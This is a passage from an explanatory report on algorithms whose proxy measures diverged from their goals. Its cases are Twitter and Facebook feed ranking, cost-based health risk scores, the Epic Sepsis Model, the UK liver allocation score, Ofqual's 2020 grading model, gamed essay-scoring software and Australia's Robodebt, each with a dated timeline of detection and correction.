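| Public disclosure | Not established | By February 2026 | Lawyers, from company documents |
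| Correction | 2012 | Surveys later, as a supplement; date not established | YouTube |

For misleading titles, the detector was the operator. For watch time, the record is too thin to name one.

### An audit of Twitter from outside

Facebook and YouTube both had internal data that outsiders lacked. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) showed how to measure a gap between engagement and value to the user without such data. The method required the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for a person, the tweets that person would have seen without the ranking, and the person's opinion of both.

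The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline while covering the screen so they couldn't read the tweets in advance. At the same moment, the researchers used Twitter's public data interface to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the participant the same questions about every tweet. The questions covered the emotions expressed in the tweet, the reader's own emotions, whether the tweet was political, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it.

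Both sets of tweets came from the same person's Twitter, with the latest tweets from followed accounts as the baseline. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, but a difference between the two sets should mostly be due to the ranking, not to which accounts the person chose to follow.

The table shows the main differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

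| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with the latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

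The last two rows measure the gap most directly. Over all tweets, people liked what the ranking chose slightly better than the latest tweets, so engagement was a weak but usable proxy. For political tweets, they liked the ranking's choices less than the latest tweets. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

A second team reached a compatible result at about the same time. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used tweets from January and February 2023 and estimated that the ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. According to Milli and colleagues, the audit also found that the ranking selected more emotional content than a chronological timeline did.

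The audit's participants were younger than Twitter's users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%), and more of them were Democrats. The researchers took a snapshot of about 20 tweets per person, so they couldn't tell whether the effect on feelings lasted. The audit may also understate the ranking's effect. If users had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded them, the chronological timeline would contain more anger too, and the difference between the two timelines would be smaller.

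What people say they want is also an imperfect measure of value. When the researchers built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they wanted, it contained less anger and partisanship, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same, while hostility towards the reader's own side fell. Someone who thinks a good feed should expose people to their opponents might see this as a new gap between the measure and value. In the journal version, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend giving stated preferences more weight alongside engagement and studying the trade-offs.

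Twitter introduced the ranked timeline in about 2016, so confirmation took between six and seven and a half years. Twitter has retrained and reweighted its models many times since, however, so the gap the audit measured may have appeared after the ranking was introduced. Twitter's own analysts may also have found the gap earlier and not disclosed it. Facebook's 2018 surveys, for example, were unknown to outsiders for three years, and might still be if Haugen had not disclosed them.

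| Event | Date | Months from start | Who | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | About 2016 | 0 | Twitter | Approximate |
| First warning | Not established | | | |
| Confirmation | Between 27 February and 26 May 2023 | 74 to 89 | University researchers | Milli and colleagues |
| Public disclosure | 26 May 2023 | 77 to 89 | The same researchers | Milli and colleagues |
| Correction | Not established | | | |

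The people on record as having noticed the flaw are academics. They relied on a data interface that Twitter controlled, so an operator that wants to avoid this kind of audit can make it much harder.

### Why operators fix some gaps and keep others

Misleading titles wasted viewers' time, but they also hurt YouTube, because a person who leaves after 15 seconds sees few adverts. Switching to watch time was good for viewers and helped YouTube towards its billion-hour goal. Facebook's managers, by contrast, knew about the problem within months, but the broader fix they considered in 2020 risked lowering the metric they used to judge the ranking. The company accepted a partial fix for civic and health posts, 18 to 24 months after the first surveys, and declined to go further if doing so would reduce engagement much.

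Money is only part of the explanation. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led a Facebook team working on the quality of the news feed, pushed to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. A person who likes or shares 1,500 posts counts for far more in an engagement ranking than one who responds to 15, and the hyperactive users were much more partisan. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried that this would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weight by 80%. In September 2018 managers told news feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". An operator can make a proxy look better by changing the goal it is meant to serve, but that wouldn't have helped much here, because the surveys that summer suggested that individual users were unhappy too.

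Operators may also overestimate how much a fix would reduce engagement. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which showing people fewer posts hostile to the other side didn't reduce how much they liked and shared. Northwestern University researchers (2026) tested a feed that gave less room to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and compared it with an engagement ranking and a chronological feed over two months. The new feed cut exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment. But some fixes do reduce engagement. In 2020, people spent less time under the chronological feed.

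An operator that knows its proxy is flawed may still not fix it if the fix looks expensive. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Its data scientists had known about the problem for about three years. The company was again responding to user surveys, but also to public criticism of how protesters had used Facebook to organise before the attack on the US Capitol that January.

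## Healthcare algorithms: cost, billing codes and short survival windows as stand-ins for need

Hospitals and health services already record diagnoses, test results and deaths, so they can check a proxy against its true objective much more easily than Facebook, which had to survey its users to find out whether they valued their feeds. But somebody has to think of checking, and an operator whose model predicts the proxy accurately may see no reason to.

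### Cost as a proxy for need

The care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used future cost as its *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that White people are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that insurance, referral patterns and how responsive clinicians are also affect how much a health system spends on a given illness.

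Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for patients with good access and $2,000 for patients with poor access. A health system offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000, and its model predicts cost perfectly.

| Chronic conditions | Cost with good access | Cost with poor access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $12,000, gets help | $8,000 |
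| 5 | $15,000, gets help | $10,000 |
| 6 | $18,000, gets help | $12,000, gets help |

The predictions match the bills in both groups, but a patient with poor access to care needs six conditions to qualify, compared with four for a patient with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of difference by comparing the health of Black and White patients with equal scores.

They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. A new label might not achieve all of that, but predicting a more direct measure of medical need did make the selection fairer and more accurate. One candidate is the number of active chronic conditions, though this is also imperfect because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it counts,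 and people with poor access to care see fewer doctors.

The comparison required each patient's score and race, plus a measure of illness that didn't come from the bills. It may not have needed many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method for choosing between total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels for the same problem. It reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label.

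A conventional validity test would have cleared the model, according to *Representational Veracity*, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that nobody inside raised the alarm because several groups of staff each lacked some of the knowledge needed to spot the problem. Data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would affect a cost-based score, compliance teams may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of past treatment. This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence from the people involved.

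The same paper notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues warned the findings might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a corrected version, but that doesn't show when, or whether, the health systems running the old one corrected theirs.

The date the software was first used is also missing. Because the software applied a fixed rule, the same comparison would probably have exposed the gap in any year of use before 2019.

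| Event | Date | Months from start | Who | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | Not established | | Health systems using the software | |
| First warning | Not established | | | |
| Confirmation | By 2019 | Unknown | Academic researchers | Obermeyer and colleagues |
| Public disclosure | 2019 | Unknown | The same researchers | Obermeyer and colleagues |
| Correction | Corrected version developed; date of use not established | Unknown | The same researchers | *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* |

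The detectors were researchers who set out to ask whether patients with equal scores were equally ill.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals use software to look for it. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is meant to alert staff to sepsis they haven't yet recognised, and the proxy for this is agreement with whatever past records label as sepsis.

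*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons why the model's first version did badly in outside tests: it used antibiotics as a predictor, its developers compared it with "nonclinical outcome labels", and it didn't transfer well between hospitals. Clinical labels come from signs of illness, such as a blood test showing that the kidneys are failing, while nonclinical labels come from administrative records, typically the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. A billing code shows that staff diagnosed sepsis and charged for treating it, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody diagnosed and is a poor guide to when the illness began.

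Using antibiotics as a predictor creates a different problem. Suppose a patient develops a fever, and at 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 10:15 the software recalculates the patient's score, which jumps above the alert threshold because the patient is now on antibiotics. The patient's organs begin to fail at 14:00. The model is credited with predicting sepsis almost four hours early, but the doctor had already ordered treatment before the alert. Because doctors are often right about who has sepsis, a model can do well this way in tests on past records.

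Outside researchers tested the model on hospital patients in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and others, reported an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, a hospital with 100 sepsis patients would get alerts for 33 of them and for 242 patients without sepsis. Earlier reports had put the accuracy higher.

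A low AUC shows that a model is inaccurate, but not whether its predictions depended on what doctors had already done. To test for that, researchers have to count only the predictions made before staff began to act. Kamran, Tjandra and others did this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, published in February 2024, between five and just over six years after the model's release. Results can vary widely with the choice of predictions and hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

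Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, addresses earlier criticisms of the method, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. In February 2025, Epic staff told Wong and colleagues in a video meeting that AUCs at three test sites ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong and colleagues then compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria and set the alert threshold at each site so the model would catch 60% of cases.

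| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis began | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

They also repeated the analysis using only predictions made before staff first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version didn't perform even moderately well by this standard, so the revision seems to have fixed much of the problem of predictions following the doctors' actions.

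The model still produces many false alarms. A hospital that wants a warning within 12 hours of the onset of sepsis would have to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each real case. The model also can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on how a study counts successes. The software recalculates scores every 15 minutes, and a typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores. If one high score at any time before sepsis counts as a success, the model's AUC at Michigan is 0.82. If each score has to predict sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC is 0.75, and only 2% of high scores are followed by sepsis in that time. The second figures are probably more useful to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert.

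Even the clinical definition depends partly on what doctors do, because it requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The study therefore excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the patient count as a sepsis case, which would inflate the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, since the rate of sepsis at each site didn't change noticeably when the new version came in. They didn't study whether the model reduces deaths.

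The outside researchers needed the model's scores, clinical records that didn't rely on the original label, and the time of every order. Hospitals using the model had all of these, but health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients. A developer that tests a model against the label it was trained on tends to confirm that the model has learned that label.

The correction also depended on each health system adopting Epic's new version. All four in the study were still using the first version for alerts two years after the 2021 validation, and switched between August 2023 and November 2024. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Patients at these 100-plus organisations were still without the correction at least six and a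 half years after the model's release.

| Event | Date | Months from start | Who | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 2018 | 0 | Epic and its client hospitals | Wong and colleagues |
| First warning | Not established | | | |
| Confirmation | By August 2021 | At most 44 | Outside researchers | Wong, Otles and others |
| Public disclosure | 2021 | 24 to 44 | The same researchers | Wong, Otles and others |
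| Correction | 2022, but later or not at all at many hospitals | 36 to 60 | Epic | Wong and colleagues |

The researchers who carried out the 2021 validation are the ones on record as noticing the flaw. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues later tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Wong and colleagues list that study among several that found the model performed poorly.

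### The Transplant Benefit Score

On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the authority that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, began using an algorithm to decide who should be offered many of the country's donated livers. For each available liver, the algorithm estimates how long every patient on the national list would live with it and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that the score applies to livers from donors who died of brain death. When a donor's heart has stopped instead, transplant centres still choose the recipient.

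The algorithm only counts survival during the first five years, so it ignores many of the extra years that young people could gain. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace this limit to the developers' data, which followed enough patients for five years but not longer. The example below uses invented patients.

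| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Years of life without one | 3 | 1 |
| Real gain | 37 | 11 |
| Years with a transplant, counting only the first five | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years without one, counting only the first five | 3 | 1 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The younger patient would gain more than three times as many years, but the older one gets the liver. The 4.5-year figure is realistic because about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so expected survival within the window is close to 4.5 years for most groups. Narayanan and colleagues point out that survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking. The algorithm mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant.

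A patient group identified the problem in 2015, between 27 and 39 months before the scheme began. It objected through official channels that a five-year cap would underestimate the years younger patients stood to gain, and that the model ignored the effect of long waits on their careers and families. Narayanan and colleagues say that, in retrospect, simulations run before launch also showed clear signs that the scheme would fall short of its aims. They say it isn't clear why the warning had no effect, and suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the bias would be.

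The simulations, which compared ranking patients by need, by likely survival after a transplant and by benefit, had also given the developers a reason to go ahead. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. The published summary doesn't make clear whether the simulations also measured life-years over a short window. If they did, they would have left out the same later years of life as the score.

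In the summer of 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* made the effect public. Before the algorithm, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Afterwards, the gap was 156 days. The headline is misleading because only the gap between the groups had roughly quadrupled. The BBC's page is undated, but it describes a patient who had been waiting for two years, since July 2021, and agediscrimination.info repeated its figures on 21 August 2023.

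That patient was Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a Financial Times investigation that November described how she learned of the algorithm by accident and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, she was told repeatedly that she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. With it, she could see how the algorithm treated younger patients without needing anyone else's records. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 couldn't score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

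Waiting times alone don't prove that the score is wrong, because younger patients may be able to wait longer. A modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues provided stronger evidence in May 2024. Seven patient groups quote it in the *NLOS Review* (2025) from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease. The study calculated scores from the records of patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit, combined with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 and over had the same typical severity of liver disease as those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger group. The difference came almost entirely from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days.

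These figures suggest that a longer window would solve only part of the problem. The cap leaves out the extra years a young person would gain after a transplant. But the algorithm also predicts that older patients will die much sooner than equally ill younger ones, and according to the study, biases in the waiting-list data may have made those predictions inaccurate. In some cases an older patient who was too well to qualify for the waiting list would outrank a younger one in urgent need.

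### Benefit or need?

NHS Blood and Transplant defended the scheme by pointing to the lives it saves. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the priority had to be stopping patients from dying on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that staff monitored the algorithm constantly and could change it, but that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

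McGowan's argument would justify putting the sickest patients first. The British Liver Trust explains that the health service considered that aim but chose benefit, meaning the most extra days of life from each transplant. That stated purpose fits an objective of maximising years of life, which the five-year window defeats, so this report counts the age effect as a gap between proxy and objective. If the objective were instead to prevent deaths on the list, longer waits for younger patients might be an unwelcome consequence of a proxy that works.

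The operator's own checks concentrated on deaths. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Follow-up studies have credited the scheme with saving lives, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the score. Under the earlier system, described in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, livers went to centres by geographic zone, so the country moved from regional to national sharing at the same time as it adopted the score. National sharing alone could have helped the sickest patients.

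The monitoring did find other faults. In September 2019 an untested software change affected which patients appeared on the lists for individual offers, and staff removed it after eight days. They also noticed that people with liver cancer were rarely getting offers. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, made the underlying problem public by reporting that, all else being equal, having cancer raised a patient's predicted survival on the waiting list. The algorithm used separate models for patients with and without cancer, based on different groups of people, so the contradiction wasn't visible in either model alone.

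NHS Blood and Transplant revised the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022 to try to correct the bias against cancer patients, but kept the five-year window. In May 2023 it also removed whether a patient was in hospital as a factor in its models for patients without cancer. In 2025 patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 revision had worked.

A formal review of the whole scheme followed. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft review, endorses recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable and to score patients by need, with measures such as quality of life. It also endorses letting patients calculate their own scores and introducing appeals. Emphasizing need would bring the stated objective closer to what the algorithm already measures, but without the weight it now gives to age. The charity was also concerned that the authority hadn't implemented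 some agreed changes in more than five years.

In November 2025 the authority's statisticians were still studying the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the researchers who criticised the algorithm in 2023, and Mumford runs the authority's transplant statistics.

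| Event | Age | Cancer | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 20 March 2018 | 20 March 2018 | NHS Blood and Transplant |
| First warning | 2015, 27 to 39 months before the start | Not established | A patient group, for age |
| Confirmation | Summer 2023 for waiting times (about 65 months); May 2024 for the score (about 73) | By October 2022 (at most 54) | Journalists, then researchers, for age; the operator's monitoring, for cancer |
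| Public disclosure | Summer 2023 (about 65 months) | By 18 March 2023 (at most 60) | BBC News, for age; Attia and colleagues, for cancer |
| Correction | None by December 2025 (over 92 months) | 4 October 2022 (about 54 months) | NHS Blood and Transplant |

The patient group that objected in 2015 detected the age problem. No scores existed yet, so the group inferred it from the description of the five-year cap.

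## Scoring systems: past grades, averaged income and earlier investigations as stand-ins for merit or fault

When schools and public agencies score people, the person scored sometimes has the best evidence of whether the score is wrong. A pupil knows what her teachers expected of her, and a former benefit claimant may still have his payslips. A liver patient, by contrast, can't tell from the length of a wait whether an algorithm has misjudged them. The four cases here differ in how much evidence people had and in how long the fault lasted.

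### A-level grades in England in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which pupils take at 18 and on which many university places depend. The government promised pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams, and this was the true objective.

Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to give each pupil a grade in each subject and to rank the pupils within each grade. The grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Teachers told Ofqual that they had mostly predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so using the grades unchanged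 would have favoured pupils with generous teachers.

Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but mostly replaced the grades. Its model used each school's past results to predict how many pupils there would get each grade in a subject, and adjusted the prediction if that year's group had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous groups. The exam boards then gave pupils the predicted grades in rank order.

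Suppose Priya is the best chemist her school has had in years, and she has 19 classmates. In the past, none of the school's chemistry pupils got an A*, 10% got an A, 20% a B, 40% a C, 20% a D and 10% an E.

| Place in the ranking | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Priya) | A* | A |
| 2 | A | A |
| 3 to 4 | A | B |
| 5 to 6 | B | B |
| 7 to 10 | B | C |
| 11 to 14 | C | C |
| 15 to 17 | C | D |
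| 18 | D | D |
| 19 to 20 | D | E |

Priya can't get an A*, however good she is, because the prediction for her school doesn't include one. Her own earlier exam results might shift the prediction a little, but she is only one pupil in 20. The two pupils at the bottom get an E because two pupils usually do, even if nobody this year is that weak. Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting those from earlier years. Priya would probably have kept her A* if she had been one of three chemists at a school that rarely taught the subject.

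Ofqual had tested several models on data from earlier years. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the chosen model's predictions for 2019 were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils. That is a lenient standard when a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade, and Priya's A would count as accurate. Ofqual also couldn't test how much error the teachers' rankings would add, because nobody had asked teachers for rankings in 2019. It found no evidence that the process was biased against any demographic group. But a strong pupil in a historically weak school is unusual, so a model can get her grade wrong and still be accurate on average.

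A set of released emails, Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), includes a critic's warning from before results day that pupils would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" and that the method would hurt improving schools. Ofqual had consulted on these points and decided to give a school's history more weight than its teachers' grades. It also decided to ignore trends of improvement because it thought including them would be unfair. Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that the model's precise details would stay private until results day, which meant outsiders couldn't try it on real pupils first.

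When A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August 2020, about 39% of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. In its report that day, Ofqual instead highlighted that 96.4% were within one grade of the teachers' grade. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how many pupils got the wrong grade. Many of the reductions were probably right, since the teachers had been too generous overall, and Ofqual conceded that "we will never know" what disappointed pupils would have scored. But a pupil like Priya could tell at once that nothing she had done could have earned her the top grade.

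The government and Ofqual dropped the calculated grades on Monday 17 August, after four days of protest. Each pupil instead received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). Ofqual could act this quickly partly because it had already collected the teachers' grades. The change led to the grade inflation that Ofqual had built the model to prevent.

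| Event | Date | Days from start | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 13 August 2020 | 0 | Ofqual and the exam boards |
| First warning | Before results day, in 2020 | Below 0 | Critics of the planned method |
| Confirmation | 13 to 17 August 2020 | 0 to 4 | Pupils and their schools |
| Public disclosure | 13 August 2020 for the full model, earlier for its outline | 0 | Ofqual |
| Correction | 17 August 2020 | 4 | The government and Ofqual |

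The detectors were the critics who worked out the problem from the planned method. Pupils then supplied the cases.

### Essay-marking software

Someone whose exam essay is marked by software usually has nothing to compare the mark with. Developers train such software on essays that people have marked. The software can't follow an argument, so it measures features that tend to go with high marks, such as length and the use of rare words, and weights them to match the human marks as closely as possible. Agreement with human raters is the proxy for a fair judgement of the writing.

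Education Week (2014) describes a 2012 demonstration in which computers' essay scores matched those of human raters reasonably well. One advocate said it had shown "conclusively" that the systems were accurate. But the essay writers were presumably trying to write well, so the demonstration doesn't show how the systems would score an essay that has the features they measure but no argument.

Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, tested this with the BABEL Generator, a program that produces grammatical nonsense. Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (30 April 2014) reported that the program took under two seconds to write an essay that could score 90% or better. One essay got 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutorial, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. The tutorial used the same technology as the second reader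 of the GMAT, a business school admissions test. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman reports high scores on every system he tried, including e-rater, which Educational Testing Service uses to produce one of the two scores on each essay in the GRE, a graduate school admissions test.

Some defenders of the software dismissed these essays as "bad faith writing", an argument that NEPC, an education policy centre, discusses and rejects. The argument has some merit, because a person also scores each GRE essay and would notice gibberish. But students using a tutorial may see only the machine's score. A human reader is also less likely to catch a sensible essay padded with long words, which might gain a point without looking suspicious. In 2014 ETS researchers found that swapping in longer, rarer words raised scores only modestly, but they had replaced just 5% of the words.

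ETS also developed a filter for essays generated by BABEL. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, who worked on it, reported in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) that software could flag these essays without adversely affecting a large set of genuine ones. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that this solved a problem that didn't exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. He had built it to show that students could add the features that scoring software rewards to any essay, however incoherent. The ETS researchers had also cautioned that BABEL was only one way of gaming the software, and that developers needed to widen what the software measures. Perelman seems to have the stronger argument, because filtering out BABEL's essays doesn't stop the software from rewarding long words.

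Honest writers can also get the wrong score. ETS researchers reported in 2012 that e-rater and human raters agreed closely for most groups of test-takers but not all. In particular, e-rater gave essays from mainland China higher scores than people did. Later ETS work found that it gave African American test-takers lower scores than human raters did. As with the hospital software that predicted costs, good overall accuracy hid differences between groups. ETS could find them because it had both scores for each essay, but a test-taker who sees only the final result cannot tell that the software marked them down.

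| Event | Nonsense essays | Differences between groups | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 1999, for e-rater on the GMAT | 1999 | ETS |
| First warning | Not established | Not established | |
| Confirmation | By April 2014 (at most 183 months) | By 2012 (at most 167) | Perelman, for nonsense; ETS, for groups |
| Public disclosure | By April 2014 | By 2012 | The same people |
| Correction | Filter for BABEL's essays reported in 2018; the reward for long words remains | Not established | ETS |

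In the recorded cases, an outside critic who could buy or borrow access to the software noticed the problem with nonsense essays, and the operator noticed the problem affecting groups.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two to look for people it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

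Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $200. Mia has no work for the first half of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Tom has the same job for half the year, but hides it and claims the full benefit during that time. For the other half he neither works nor claims. Both earn $26,000 in the year, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight and would entitle each of them to only $200 a fortnight in benefit.

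| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Correct benefit, from real earnings | $7,800 | $0 |
| True debt | $0 | $7,800 |
| Benefit due according to averaged earnings | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Debt according to averaging | $5,200 | $5,200 |

In this example, which uses invented rates, Mia owes nothing and Tom owes $7,800, but both get a bill for $5,200. Averaging income works for people who earn about the same all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular.

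Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the department didn't pass this advice on. The advice concerned the law, but the legal fault and the false debts both arose because averaging ignored when people had earned their money.

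APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016. The first debt disproved with payslips is hard to date, but by then the people complaining included some who said they owed nothing. Members of an appeals tribunal also struck down averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts that in September 2017, as people questioned whether averaging was lawful, the Department of Social Services' lawyers looked for advice to justify it.

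The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and it ended in 2020, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then the government had recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme from August 2022. She concluded that income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. In the preface to her July 2023 report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and officials who went to great lengths to help ministers find savings. Those savings also made the scheme look successful, because money recovered through errors counted as a result. If Mia paid her bill,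 for example, the department recovered $5,200.

WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the scheme's architects, covers a chapter of the report that was sealed for about three years. In that chapter, Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015, had failed to make sure it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, reasoning that he was entitled to rely on his officials' advice. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million to settle a class action.

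| Event | Date | Months from start | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 2015, first as a pilot | 0 | Department of Human Services |
| First warning | November 2014 | 1 to 13 before | Legal advisers to the Department of Social Services |
| Confirmation | By the end of 2016 (inferred from public complaints) | At most 24 | Recipients |
| Public disclosure | By the end of 2016 | At most 24 | Recipients and other critics |
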